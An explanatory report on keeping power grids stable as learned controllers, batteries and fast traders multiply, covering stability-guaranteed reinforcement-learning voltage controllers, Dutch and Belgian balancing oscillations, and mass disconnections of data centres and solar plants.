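A straight-line response is rarely the fastest way to bring a voltage back, and reinforcement learning can find better ones. But standard methods discourage instability only by penalizing its effects during training. Shi, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control*, point out that this doesn't prove stability, which must hold even in the worst case. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021), which also develops learned controllers with a stability guarantee, notes that most earlier work neglected stability or checked it only by simulation.

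Shi and colleagues restrict the shape of each controller's response. Each controller sets how fast reactive power changes, rather than its level, so it keeps adjusting until the voltage returns to its allowed band. It must make no change while the voltage is inside the band, and outside the band its correction must keep growing with the deviation, without an upper limit. They build each controller from a neural network that can only represent such responses, so the restriction holds during and after training.

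They prove that the voltages then return to the band from any starting point. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that resembles stored energy and keeps falling until every voltage is back in the band. The proof also relies on a property of X that holds for every tree-shaped feeder, whatever the lengths of its lines. Earlier work on frequency control found a very similar condition.

This result strongly supports per-agent constraints, because an inspector could check each controller's shape without knowing anything about the network. But the theorem assumes that controllers act continuously, whereas real inverters measure and act at intervals. Feng and colleagues extended the proof to controllers that act every ΔT seconds, which required a second condition. The slopes must also stay below (2/ΔT) X⁻¹, meaning that (2/ΔT) X⁻¹ minus the matrix of slopes has only positive eigenvalues.

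In the two-inverter example, with a ΔT of 1, a single controller of this type could have a slope of up to 2, but two with equal slopes must each stay below 1.11. An inspector can check either controller against that limit without looking at the other, but calculating the limit requires knowing X. Controllers that act twice as often can have slopes twice as steep. Feng and colleagues describe their method as needing no model of the network, but this is true only if the controllers act so often that their slopes never reach the cap.

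The experiments compared three kinds of controller on simulated test networks: an optimised straight-line rule, an ordinary learned controller (DDPG), and the same learning method with the guaranteed shape. Each test had 500 disturbances. A failure means at least one connection point was still more than 5% from its nominal voltage after 100 steps.

| Test network | Failures, ordinary learning | Failures, guaranteed shape | Mean recovery steps, straight line | Mean recovery steps, guaranteed shape | Mean recovery steps, ordinary learning when it succeeded |
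|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 points, single-phase | about 63% | 0 | 41.3 | 32.4 | 29.1 |
| 13 points, three-phase | 66% | 0 | 19.8 | 14.6 | 5.4 |
| 123 points, three-phase | 57.2% | 0 | 18.2 | 12.7 | 6.1 |

The ordinary controllers were the fastest when they worked, although the disturbances they handled may have been easier. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape required for the guarantee, which makes the neural network less flexible. In the first network, ordinary learning left only about 10% of the connection points outside their limits, but that was enough to make most of the scenarios fail. The guarantee covers only points that have a controller, so a house without one has no formal protection, even if it sits between two inverters that are working properly.

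### Controllers that keep learning in service

Dong and Cui (2026), in *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution*, let each controller adjust its slope during operation. The controller records a batch of voltages with its slope fixed, then adjusts the slope and repeats the process. In the linear model, each controller can calculate from its own record alone how a change in its slope would affect voltage deviations across the whole network. The controllers therefore improve a shared objective without exchanging messages or knowing X.

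The stability proof does depend on X. It requires every combination of slopes the controllers may choose to lie below 2X⁻¹. Raising any slope makes this condition harder to meet, so it's enough to check it with every slope at its maximum. If the condition holds there, the controllers can learn freely within their ranges. Whoever sets the maximum slopes still has to know the network well enough to do so.

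The paper tested learning controllers on a simulated 33-point network, using 30 days of demand and solar profiles built from measurements in California. Voltages were outside their limits for an average of 0.9 minutes a day, compared with 20.8 minutes for controllers with fixed slopes. On the day the paper shows in detail, demand rose after 3 pm and the learning controllers raised their slopes in response. The same kind of increase could push five learning batteries past a loop gain of 1, but it is harmless if slopes stay below properly set maximums. The comparison may overstate the benefit of learning, since the fixed slopes suited earlier conditions and nobody retuned them.

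### Penalties, corrections and multipliers

Other methods limit the voltage itself without restricting the shape of the controller's response. Researchers often use them for agents whose main job is something other than voltage control, such as earning money from a battery or charging cars. These agents mostly adjust real power, the kind that delivers energy.

The simplest method is to subtract a penalty from an agent's reward during training whenever a voltage leaves its limits. The agent may still learn to cause a violation if doing so gains more reward than the penalty takes away. A safety layer instead changes an agent's action before it takes effect.

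*Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (Mylonas, Varvarigos and Tsaousoglou, 2025) compares the two on a simulated 33-point network. Five buildings with solar panels and batteries are paid to discharge their batteries or use less electricity, and they learn when to do so. In Safe-MADDPG, the version with a safety layer, each building's learned policy proposes an action. A statistical model predicts the resulting voltages at all 33 points, and an optimiser makes the smallest overall change to the proposals that brings every predicted voltage within limits.

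In a one-week test, Safe-MADDPG had no voltage violations, while two learning methods that used penalties, MADDPG and MAPPO, had one and three respectively. These counts are too small to show much about rare failures. The penalty was also light. Exceeding a limit by 1% of nominal voltage cost an agent about one cent, so a heavier penalty might have prevented some of the violations. Safe-MADDPG fell 12% short of the best result possible with perfect foresight, compared with 15% and 16% for the other two.

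The safety layer needs all five proposals at once before it can correct any of them, so it is not a per-agent constraint. Each building keeps its own policy, but a central system has to check the proposals at every step. Safety also depends on the accuracy of the voltage predictions. Their average error was about 0.14% of nominal voltage, and the optimiser allows a predicted voltage to sit exactly at the limit, with no margin for error. Mylonas and colleagues wanted a method that would not require building owners to have the operator's network data. However, they trained the predictor on power-flow simulations, which require such data, so they have yet to show that measurements alone would be enough.

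A Lagrange multiplier automatically raises or lowers the penalty during training, like the price on grid power that let seven buildings share a limit. *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to four simulated charging stations with ten chargers each. After training, each station decides for itself and can observe voltages and loads only at its own connection point and the adjacent ones.

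Over 100 simulated test days, the paper's method still had voltage violations, which averaged 0.42% of nominal voltage. The averages for the three comparison methods were 0.61% (MAPPO), 0.78% (MATD3) and 0.93% (MASAC). The paper's headline reduction of about 45% matches the comparison with MATD3. Compared with MAPPO, the best of the three, the reduction is 31%.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of this improvement came from the multiplier, because the winning system had a second new component, a neural network that processes the recent history of prices, loads and charging demand. The multiplier applied to a single total that combined voltage violations with unmet charging demand, so the stations could offset worse voltages by charging cars more fully. An operator who needs a firm voltage limit would have to constrain the two separately.

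*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes two more general weaknesses. The multiplier's updates can be unstable in practice, and feedback becomes scarcer as violations become rarer, which makes the last few hard to eliminate.

The building and charging-station experiments also test a different danger from the one in the two-inverter example. They measure how often or how far voltages leave their limits, whatever the cause, and a heavy load can push voltages past those limits without any controller reacting to another. Neither method has a proof that the agents' responses will settle. If inverters on the same line are also correcting the voltage, their corrections may not converge even when real power stays within safe bounds.

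### When the network or its devices change

The slope limits depend on X, and operators may not know X well. Shi and colleagues note that operators reconfigure their networks and that the properties of lines change with age, temperature and humidity. In the two-inverter example, slopes of 0.5 give a gain of 0.9, which looks safe. But if the line's true reactance, which determines X, is 15% higher than in the operator's records, the gain is 1.035 and the voltages never settle. Researchers have begun to address this, for example in *Online learning for robust voltage control under uncertain grid topology* (2023). But Feng and colleagues, like Dong and Cui, report results on networks whose wiring stays the same.

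Adding devices causes problems here, as it did with the batteries. A third inverter with a slope of 0.5 raises the combined gain from 0.9 to 1.3. The shape condition of Shi and colleagues would still work, since it holds for any number of controllers that act continuously, but the slope cap for controllers that act at intervals would not. Safe-MADDPG would need a new voltage predictor, because the old one has no input for a sixth building. The set of agents stayed fixed in all of the experiments with learned controllers.

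These experiments also did not mix products from different manufacturers. In each one, a single research team trained all the agents with the same method and had them act at the same intervals. Zhou and colleagues allow each inverter its own slope, but their theorem assumes that they all follow droop control and update together. On a real street, one manufacturer's inverter might set its reactive power every second while another's adjusts its own several times a second. Neither the droop theorem nor the slope cap for learned controllers covers such a mixture.

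All the results come from simulation, although several use recorded demand or solar data. Computing speed is unlikely to be a problem on real equipment, because Feng and colleagues' controllers choose an action in less than a millisecond. Measurement delay could matter more. In the linear model, if each measurement reaches the controllers one step late, the cap for the two learned controllers falls from 1.11 to 0.56. A pair with slopes of 0.8 would therefore settle in a simulation that left out this delay but oscillate on the real line.

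## Can batteries that each help balance the grid make it swing?

Inverters on the same street disturb one another through the wires they share, but batteries at opposite ends of a country can do so by responding to the same online data. TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, publishes how much reserve power it is calling for. According to TenneT's *Balance delta*, it records the volumes it is requesting in each direction halfway through every minute, along with the prices of the highest and lowest active bids. Firms use these figures to decide when passive balancing will be profitable.

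The Dutch regulator, ACM, calls the practice an important part of the country's balancing market in its *Codebesluit transparantie dubbele prijsstelling onbalansverrekening*. TenneT also encourages it, and sped up publication of the data around March 2022, according to the version history of its *Onbalansprijssystematiek* (2022). But the data still arrive a few minutes late, so each firm reacts to a gap that others may already have closed. It also can't see what the others are about to do.

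### The Dutch swings

In November 2024, TenneT reported persistent oscillations of up to 1 gigawatt (GW) in the reserve power it was calling for. It attributed them to balance responsible parties reacting very quickly and in large volumes to its published data. *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing* (Lips and Lens, 2025) quotes TenneT's warning that the oscillations "pose a risk to the system stability of the entire continent".

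The most detailed public evidence is in Netbeheer Nederland's *Codewijzigingsvoorstel beperking regelsnelheid passief meeregelen*, a rule change that the association of Dutch network operators proposed to ACM in March 2025. It shows one morning when the national imbalance swung with an amplitude of 1 GW between 8 and 10 o'clock. Meters at four large sites showed them switching on and off rapidly during the same two hours. The operators argue that weather is unlikely to be the cause, because the sites switched at the same time.

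Typical swings were much smaller. The operators compared the imbalance in each minute with the average for its quarter-hour. The difference averaged about 40 MW in November and December 2023 and about 60 MW in July and August 2024. Part of this 50% increase may be seasonal, because more solar power is available to switch off in summer.

A difference in speed causes much of the problem. TenneT's automatic reserves need up to five minutes to deliver in full, so they change by about 20% of their capacity per minute. Batteries and solar inverters can change their output within seconds. Suppose the grid is 500 MW short and TenneT is running 500 MW of reserves to cover the gap. Fast plants respond to the high price by adding another 500 MW almost at once. The grid now has a surplus of 500 MW, but TenneT can withdraw only 100 MW of reserves per minute. Once the reserves are gone, the data no longer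 give the fast plants a reason to add power, so they stop. The original shortage then returns much faster than the reserves can.

Batteries were only some of the agents involved. The operators saw the fast responses mainly when the price for reducing output was low, which is when wind and solar farm owners gain most from switching off. *aFRR Bidding Strategies for Home Battery Aggregators*, from Delft University of Technology, also links oscillations to sudden, simultaneous passive balancing by companies that control many household batteries, such as Zonneplan. The public record doesn't show how many of these agents learned from experience, and a fixed price threshold would be enough to produce the behaviour without any learning.

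It also doesn't show exactly who caused the swings. Two industry associations, Energie-Nederland and Energy Storage NL, accepted that the swings were real and undesirable, but said nobody knew precisely where they came from.

The Dutch two-price rule already penalised some of this behaviour. It applies when TenneT has called for both more and less power within a quarter-hour and its net request has moved back and forth. If the request climbs steadily from −50 MW to +100 MW, the single price remains, but if it then falls, two prices apply. The operators report that on extreme days these two-price periods, known as regulation state 2, reached 75% of quarter-hours. The swings were therefore reducing the reward for passive balancing, but this had not stopped them.

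### Slower data and a proposed speed limit

On 3 December 2024, TenneT increased the delay in its data from two minutes to five. It expected firms to respond less if they were less sure of the result. Lips and Lens report that TenneT also held more reserves and redesigned the controller that activates them. According to Netbeheer Nederland, one aim was to activate less reserve while the imbalance was swinging strongly. Reserves that arrive after an imbalance has reversed make the new imbalance larger.

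Accounts of the longer delay differ. TenneT told an industry meeting on 13 February 2025 that the situation had improved somewhat but was still outside the range it could manage well. Spectral's *The Dutch Imbalance Market* (2025), a blog post by a company that helps solar and wind owners respond to imbalance prices, reports that two-price periods were just as common with a five-minute delay as with a two-minute one. It also says that TenneT later reversed the change and tuned its controller instead.

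Both accounts could be right. Even a small back-and-forth movement can make a quarter-hour a two-price period, so the swings may have shrunk without these periods becoming rarer. Spectral has a commercial interest in faster data. TenneT also changed its reserves and controller, so neither account isolates the effect of the delay.

The March 2025 proposal would have limited how fast any plant, battery or flexible consumer responding to TenneT's data could change its power. The limit was 20% of capacity per minute, or 100 MW per minute for capacities above 500 MW. Equipment that could not keep to the limit would have had to stop responding to the data. The existing code required newer large generators to be able to limit their rate of change to 20%, but did not require them to use that setting. It set no such requirement for older generators, batteries or flexible demand.

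TenneT had already asked firms several times to adopt the limit voluntarily. Some refused as long as it was not in the code, because their competitors might not comply. A firm that slowed down alone would have lost income while the swings continued.

Lips and Lens list the speed limit among the measures TenneT took, but it never became a binding rule. The operators withdrew the proposal in January 2026. Netbeheer Nederland's *Intrekken codewijzigingsvoorstel operationele maximale regelsnelheid* (2026) cites doubts about enforcement. ACM did not understand how the operators would check whether a plant was responding to the published data. The operators promised a broader proposal later in 2026.

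This per-agent speed limit applied only when a firm was responding to the price. Firms could still move quickly to follow an operator's instruction or to correct an imbalance in their own portfolio. A meter at one site can measure speed but not the reason for it, so the meter alone can't show whether a firm broke the limit.

Even perfect enforcement would not have limited the total response. A fleet of 2,500 MW that obeys the limit can change its output by 500 MW in a minute, and a fleet of 5,000 MW can change it by 1,000 MW. The industry associations made this argument, noting that the troublesome swings were about 1,000 to 1,500 MW within a few minutes. TenneT replied that firms would always amplify the swings if they moved faster than its reserves, so it saw the limit as permanent. But a fleet held to the same percentage limit as the reserves can still change its output by more megawatts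 per minute if it is larger than they are.

The operators had considered other remedies. Faster reserves would take a long time to introduce and would not fully stop the oscillations. They ruled out accepting the swings as a normal feature of a flexible grid, because other European operators were already complaining about the effect on frequency and an extreme case could cause an emergency. TenneT also rejected fully real-time data. It agreed that firms might then stop in time, but feared that some would use the data to manipulate the price.

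### A game between two firms

To study how firms decide whether to respond, Lips and Lens simulate the sudden loss of a 200 MW power plant in a model of Germany's reserves. Two firms, each able to supply 150 MW, independently choose whether to help. If only one responds, the grid is still 50 MW short, but if both do, it has a surplus of 100 MW.

A firm that responds alone earns a gain g. If both respond, each loses l. In this table, firm 1's payoff comes first.

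| | Firm 2 stays out | Firm 2 responds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 stays out | 0, 0 | 0, g |
| Firm 1 responds | g, 0 | −l, −l |

The game has two Nash equilibria in which exactly one firm responds. Either is good for the grid, but each firm prefers the one in which it earns g. If the firms are identical and can't communicate, they have no obvious way to agree on who should stay out.

The firms may instead choose at random. If firm 2 responds with probability p, firm 1 can expect to earn (1 − p)g − pl by responding and nothing by staying out. The two options are equally good when p = g/(g + l). If both firms respond with this probability, neither can do better by changing its behaviour, so this is also an equilibrium, called a mixed one. Both firms then respond, and so overreact, in a fraction p² of games, and each earns nothing on average.

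To find g and l, Lips and Lens calculated each firm's income over two quarter-hours. Under German pricing, the imbalance price reflects the average cost of the reserves used during the period. Under Dutch pricing, it reflects the cost at the most expensive moment, and the two-price rule applies. The firms decided 1, 5 or 10 minutes after the outage and could change their output by either 400% or 20% of capacity per minute.

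Lips and Lens also simulated firms that learn. Each firm keeps a score for responding and another for staying out. It updates both scores using the profit it earned and, in some versions, part of the profit the other choice would have earned. The higher an option's score, the more likely the firm is to choose it. The table gives the percentage of games in which both firms respond, with the learning results averaged over many settings and starting points.

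| Minutes after outage | Speed per minute | Mixed equilibrium, German pricing | Mixed equilibrium, Dutch pricing | Learning, German pricing | Learning, Dutch pricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400% | 14% | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 22% | 19% | 18% | 15% |
| 5 | 400% | 38% | 25% | 22% | 16% |
| 5 | 20% | 45% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| 10 | 400% | 49% | 35% | 25% | 19% |
| 10 | 20% | 50% | 50% | 26% | 23% |

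Overreactions become more common when firms decide later. With fast equipment and German pricing, the loss from a joint response falls from 0.44 (on a relative scale) when firms decide at minute 1 to 0.13 at minute 10, while the gain from responding alone hardly changes. This is probably because by minute 10 the operator has been buying extra power for most of the quarter-hour, so the price for the period stays attractive even if the firms create a surplus in its last few minutes.

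This casts doubt on TenneT's longer delay. If it moves decisions from minute 1 to minute 5, the chance that fast equipment overreacts in the mixed equilibrium rises from 13% to 25% under Dutch pricing. However, TenneT wanted the delay to make firms uncertain enough to stay out, and the model can't be used to test whether that works because its firms know exactly what they stand to gain or lose.

The speed limit also makes overreactions slightly more likely, but it may still help the grid because reserves have more time to follow a slow response. Lips and Lens count only how often both firms respond, not how large or sudden the resulting swing is.

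Lips and Lens conclude that the risk is inherent in passive balancing. Their learning results support this only if firms choose somewhat randomly. Two firms that decided by coin toss would overreact in 25% of games, which is close to the learning results for late decisions under German pricing. When the simulated firms always chose the option with the higher score, they overreacted in an average of 0.5% of games or less in every scenario. In most of these runs, one firm learned to respond and the other to stay out.

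Real firms would probably find it harder to settle into such roles, because dozens of them take part, their available capacity changes every hour, and new ones keep joining. Lips and Lens find that a rule change or a new player can set off another round of learning, with more overreactions until it settles. They suggest letting firms communicate so that the firms can take turns. Taking turns would benefit both the firms and the grid in the model, although a channel between competitors would need safeguards against price-fixing.

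### A growing fleet on the Belgian grid

The two-firm game does not show how much passive balancing is too much. *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues, 2026) studies this by adding batteries to a simulation of the Belgian grid in 2023.

Their batteries discharge at full power when the latest published price is above an upper threshold, charge at full power when it is below a lower threshold, and otherwise do nothing. Each battery must also stay within its storage capacity and a limit on charging cycles. Near a threshold, the loop gain is extremely high because a tiny change in price can switch a battery from idle to full power.

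Bruninx and colleagues set the thresholds using prices from 2022. Some batteries maximise expected profit, while others give up some profit to reduce their average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes. The cautious batteries have higher thresholds, so the batteries don't all switch at the same price. Once the thresholds are set, the batteries follow fixed rules and learn nothing from the results.

In each simulated minute, the program adds the batteries' output to the imbalance that Belgium recorded at the time. It then covers what remains with the cheapest reserve bids that suppliers had offered and calculates a new price. The batteries receive this price two minutes later, and their response changes the next imbalance.

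Adding 200 MW of batteries made large imbalances less frequent and cut the operator's balancing costs by about 12.5%, to their lowest level in the study. With more batteries, costs rose again as the operator increasingly paid for reserves to correct the batteries' overshoots. At 450 MW and above, costs were higher than with no added batteries.

The exact figure of 450 MW depends on the model's simplifications. The simulated operator adjusts its automatic reserves every minute, while the real one does so every 4 seconds. The model leaves out the reserves that Belgium now shares with other countries. The batteries' thresholds come from prices in a year without the added fleet, so the batteries never adapt to the swings they cause. Real traders would probably adjust their rules, though not necessarily enough to stop the swings.

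### How swings disappear from the average

As Bruninx and colleagues added batteries, the imbalances measured each minute grew, but the 15-minute averages barely changed because surpluses and shortages within the same quarter-hour cancelled out.

In a simplified example, the grid is 100 MW short, and batteries totalling 200 MW respond to the imbalance as it was two minutes earlier. They discharge at full power if there was a shortage and stop if there was a surplus. The shortage lasts for two minutes before the batteries respond and create a surplus of 100 MW. Two minutes later they respond to the surplus by stopping, and the shortage returns.

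Over 15 minutes, the grid is 100 MW short for eight minutes and has a surplus of 100 MW for seven. The imbalance is always 100 MW, as large as if the batteries had stayed idle, but the average is a shortage of only 6.7 MW, which makes the period look almost perfectly balanced. The operator now also has to deal with seven reversals.

Settlement makes this worse because it is also based only on the total for the quarter-hour. In the example, a 5 MW battery discharges for seven minutes and delivers about 0.58 MWh. If the settlement price is attractive, the firm earns money on all of that energy, including the part that added to a surplus. Unlike a single price, the Dutch two-price rule can reduce or remove this reward.

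A firm would also gain little if its battery stopped responding. If a 5 MW battery leaves the 200 MW fleet, the surplus falls from 100 MW to 95 MW and the swing continues. The firm loses all its income from responding but receives only a tiny share of the benefit to the grid.

The Belgian results fit this explanation. Profit per megawatt of battery capacity fell steeply until the fleet reached about 200 MW, then more slowly. It was still positive at 450 MW and above, where the batteries were already raising the operator's costs. These profits exclude grid fees, so some owners might stop earlier. From 100 MW upwards, the most cautious batteries earned more than those with medium thresholds, perhaps because they acted only when the imbalance was large enough to make an overshoot less likely.

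Profits have also fallen in the Netherlands. Spectral estimates that the most solar owners could earn by switching off in response to imbalance prices, given perfect price forecasts, fell by 53–71% from 2023/2024 to 2024/2025. For wind owners, it fell by 44–63%. Spectral adds that returns from fixed rules have shrunk or turned negative. Lower profits should push some firms to leave or improve their methods. However, Spectral sells such improvements, and other changes in the market may have contributed to the decline.

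### Three price formulas

Bruninx and colleagues also tested whether a better imbalance price could prevent the overshoots. They compared the Belgian formula with two alternatives proposed by Elia, Belgium's grid operator.

The existing formula has a deadband, a range of imbalances in which the price is meant to give firms no reason to respond. If the average imbalance so far in the quarter-hour is within 25 MW of zero, the price is the midpoint between the cheapest available bids for extra and reduced output. Outside the deadband, the price depends on the reserves Elia has used. In a shortage, it is the higher of the prices for automatic and manual reserves, and in a surplus it is the lower. The price can therefore jump when the imbalance moves from 24 MW to 26 MW.

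One of Elia's proposals smooths this jump by using a weighted average of the midpoint price and the reserve price. In the version tested, the midpoint price has a weight of exp(−(x/25)⁴), where x is the average imbalance in megawatts. This weight is 97% at 10 MW, 37% at 25 MW and almost zero at 40 MW, and the reserve price has the remaining weight.

The other proposal averages the prices of automatic and manual reserves, weighted by how much of each the operator has used. Suppose Elia covers a shortage with 40 MW of automatic reserves at €100 per MWh and 10 MW of manual reserves at €400. The existing formula gives a price of €400, while the weighted average is €160. The lower price would reach fewer batteries' upper thresholds, so fewer would respond.

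| Formula | Balancing costs in the simulation | Effect on price signals |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | Lower than the weighted average with a small fleet | Strong signals, but more extreme prices |
| Smoothed deadband | Similar to the existing formula | No jump at the edge of the deadband |
| Weighted average | Lowest of the three from 300 MW | Fewer extreme prices, but a weaker signal |

The strong signals helped while the grid could use a larger response, but beyond that point they caused more overshoots. As the fleet grew, prices published during the quarter-hour also predicted the final price less reliably, mainly under the existing and smoothed formulas. The weighted average had fewer very large errors but a higher typical error.

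Under every formula, costs first fell and then rose. Bruninx and colleagues therefore consider it more important to reduce oscillations within the quarter-hour than to choose the best formula. They suggest that operators could require batteries to respond gradually or penalise those that contribute to large overshoots. The Dutch experience suggests that either rule would be hard to enforce, since operators would have to identify which batteries had responded.

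### What passive balancing has achieved

Dutch operators wanted to slow passive balancing but keep it. They rejected withdrawing the data altogether because TenneT would then have to buy much more balancing energy, which would use up flexible plants and batteries that the country also needs to prevent shortages and relieve congested lines. Tolstrup and colleagues add that passive balancing draws on equipment that can't take part in the reserve markets and is often cheaper.

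Belgium's longer record is also encouraging, because its reserve needs have remained broadly stable since 2012 even as wind and solar power have expanded. This is at least consistent with passive balancing contributing substantially, and with the simulated savings from a moderately sized fleet.

Germany has roughly halved its reserves while adding wind and solar power, but passive balancing can explain less of that reduction. Its grid operators have pooled their reserves, and firms can correct their schedules by trading quarter-hour blocks of power shortly before delivery. Germany also hadn't adopted the Dutch approach. In February 2025, Energie-Nederland said that one German operator was still only considering passive balancing.

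Röben (2022), as cited by Lips and Lens, suggests that publishing near-real-time data in Germany would reduce the cost of reserves. A German simulation study also found no critical overshoot. These findings don't contradict the Dutch swings or the Belgian simulation, because the result depends on how much capacity responds and how quickly. A response that reduces a large gap in Germany could easily overshoot a smaller one in Belgium.

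The Dutch swings have not prevented the wider European grid from meeting its frequency target either. According to ENTSO-E's *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026), frequency in continental Europe was more than 0.05 Hz from its target for 13,922 minutes in 2025, below the limit of 15,000 and lower than in 2023 or 2024. Continental Europe exceeded the limit in 2023, but ENTSO-E names Bulgaria and France as the largest contributors to the increase. TenneT's warning describes a risk rather than a recorded breakdown, but it may still be justified, because an annual total can't rule out dangerous moments.

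### Would agents that know their own effect do better?

The Belgian batteries act as if they can't influence the price. A more sophisticated agent would account for its own response shrinking the gap and lowering the price, so it would hold some power back. Researchers have built such agents with reinforcement learning and with optimisers that plan several steps ahead. But according to Bruninx and colleagues, this work considers one participant at a time and doesn't test what happens when many such agents share a grid.

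The learning firms in Lips and Lens are the closest available test. They learn from profits that depend on both firms' choices, and they still overreact unless they consistently pick the option with the better record. But they can only respond fully or stay out, so they can't learn to supply a little less, which is the main benefit a firm would get from understanding its effect on the price.

A simple calculation suggests that advantage would be enough if each firm correctly predicted what all the others would do. Suppose the grid is 100 MW short and the profit per megawatt-hour is proportional to the gap that remains, turning into a loss if the firms overshoot. Each of n firms would then supply 100/(n + 1) MW. Five firms would supply about 83 MW in total, leaving a gap of about 17 MW, and the total would stay below 100 MW however many firms joined.

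The result is different if each firm understands its own effect but assumes that the others will repeat their last action. When there is a shortage of 100 MW and no one else has responded, each firm earns most by supplying 50 MW. Two firms together supply 100 MW in the first round, 50 MW in the second and 75 MW in the third, and gradually settle at about 67 MW. Five firms together supply 250 MW in the first round. Each then expects 200 MW from the others and absorbs 50 MW, which turns the shortage of 100 MW into one of 350 MW. If each firm can supply or absorb at most 50 MW, the group keeps switching between supplying 250 MW and absorbing 250 MW.

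Three or more firms that reason this way never settle. Gradual adjustment helps, as it did for the inverters. If each firm moves only halfway to its preferred output in each round, five firms settle, but seven do not.

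## Have rule-abiding devices and traders caused shortfalls and price spikes in real grids?

The Dutch oscillations strained TenneT's reserves without causing a breakdown. Elsewhere, devices with fixed rules have caused more serious trouble by disconnecting in larger groups than operators had planned for. Traders have also left a grid short of power, although the regulator found that some of them had broken the rules. In their findings, officials did not blame learning software for any of these events.

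### What the reserves are meant to cover

In continental Europe, the fastest reserve must cover a sudden loss or surplus of 3,000 MW, about the output of two very large nuclear reactors. The EU's 2017 guideline on transmission system operation sets this reference incident.

No single machine is that large, but a group of devices with the same setting can be. Suppose there are 2,000 solar plants of 2 MW, and each has a 1% chance of disconnecting when a nearby line fails. If they disconnect independently, the operator loses 40 MW per failure on average and almost never more than 80 MW. If they share a setting that disconnects them all in one failure out of a hundred, the average loss is still 40 MW, but the operator loses all 4,000 MW at once when it happens.

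German connection rules once contained such a setting. From the mid-2000s, small solar inverters had to switch off when the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This made sense while solar power was rare, because each inverter that switched off reduced the surplus. But containment reserve is also fully used at 50.2 Hz. If a surplus of 3,000 MW pushed the frequency that high and 9,000 MW of solar power then switched off, the surplus would become a shortage of 6,000 MW, twice the reference incident.

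In 2012, a German federal ordinance required several hundred thousand existing installations to be retrofitted. Many inverters now reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises above 50.2 Hz, while others cut off at different frequencies spread over a range. These limits still apply to each inverter separately, but they were chosen with the total response in mind. Germany made the change before a mass disconnection happened, so the case shows a hazard rather than a failure.

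### Data centres in Virginia

Data centres in Virginia have disconnected from the grid en masse three times since 2024. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the United States and Canada, investigated the first incident. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, it began at about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, when a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt (kV) line.

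Many line faults disappear by themselves, so automatic equipment tries to reconnect a line soon after a fault. In this case, the equipment tried three times from each end of the line. Because the fault was permanent, the voltage dipped six times within 82 seconds. The line's protection worked correctly and ended each dip within 66 milliseconds.

About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared because data centres' own protection systems, not the utility, disconnected them from the grid and moved them to backup power.

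A data centre typically switches to batteries when the voltage dips and returns to the grid when the voltage recovers. Some sites use a flywheel and a diesel engine instead, and usually need someone to reconnect them by hand. Others switch to backup power after a set number of dips, typically three in one minute, and stay on it until someone reconnects them.

The first three dips came within 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the line's reconnection sequence and the data centres' counting rule. Each is reasonable on its own. If the line's equipment had waited longer between reconnection attempts, so that no three dips fell within a minute, the counting rule would not have moved any site to backup power.

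Losing demand creates a surplus of power, so the frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. The local voltage reached 7% above nominal before operators brought it down. Neither rise was dangerous. NERC was more concerned that planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large generators but not for the loss of this much demand.

A second event in February 2025 also removed about 1,500 MW of demand. The third, on 22 July 2026, was much larger. According to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line out of service at 7:56 am. Data centres with a combined demand of 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This raised the grid voltage, and a second group with 1,099 MW of demand then left the grid too. Total demand on PJM's system fell by about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the two groups combined, perhaps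 because some sites had already returned.

PJM corrected the imbalance within nine minutes, well inside the 30 that NERC allows. But in the 2026 event, the second group of data centres reacted to a disturbance that the first group had caused, which is how a cascade starts. The 2024 review did not describe this kind of chain reaction, as the data centres in that event reacted to faults on a line.

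The data centres broke no reliability standard, because NERC's standards did not apply to them. Their protection systems kept the computers running, as the owners intended. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said of the sites that "we feel they are disconnecting too early". The sites disconnected according to fixed thresholds and counters, so no learning was involved.

NERC set up a task force on large loads in August 2024 (*Large Loads Action Plan*, 2026). In May 2026 it issued an alert with seven recommended actions (*Essential Action to Industry*, 2026). Under one of them, planners would identify faults that could make many data centres disconnect together, and tell the people who plan reserves how many megawatts each fault could remove. Those people would then account for shared settings when sizing reserves. However, grid companies face no penalty for ignoring the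 recommendations.

Six days before the July 2026 event, the federal regulator FERC ordered NERC to write enforceable standards and submit the first of them by the end of the year. PJM doesn't expect the minimum requirements for staying connected through a disturbance until 2027. In September, PJM (2026) proposed connection requirements of its own. NERC and PJM both submitted proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026), *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

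### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. It was Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first there to begin with voltages rising too high. ENTSO-E appointed 49 experts from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators to investigate, and their *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) finds no single cause.

POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that power had twice begun to swing back and forth across the grid in the half hour before the collapse. Operators stopped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but these measures left the lines more lightly loaded, which pushes voltage up.

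From 12:32, large solar and wind plants in Spain reduced their output by about 500 MW. These plants operated at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the real power they produced. For example, a plant that absorbs 20 megavars while producing 100 MW will absorb only 10 megavars at 50 MW, regardless of the voltage. Every reduction in output therefore raised the voltage. An inverter with droop control would have absorbed more reactive power as the voltage rose.

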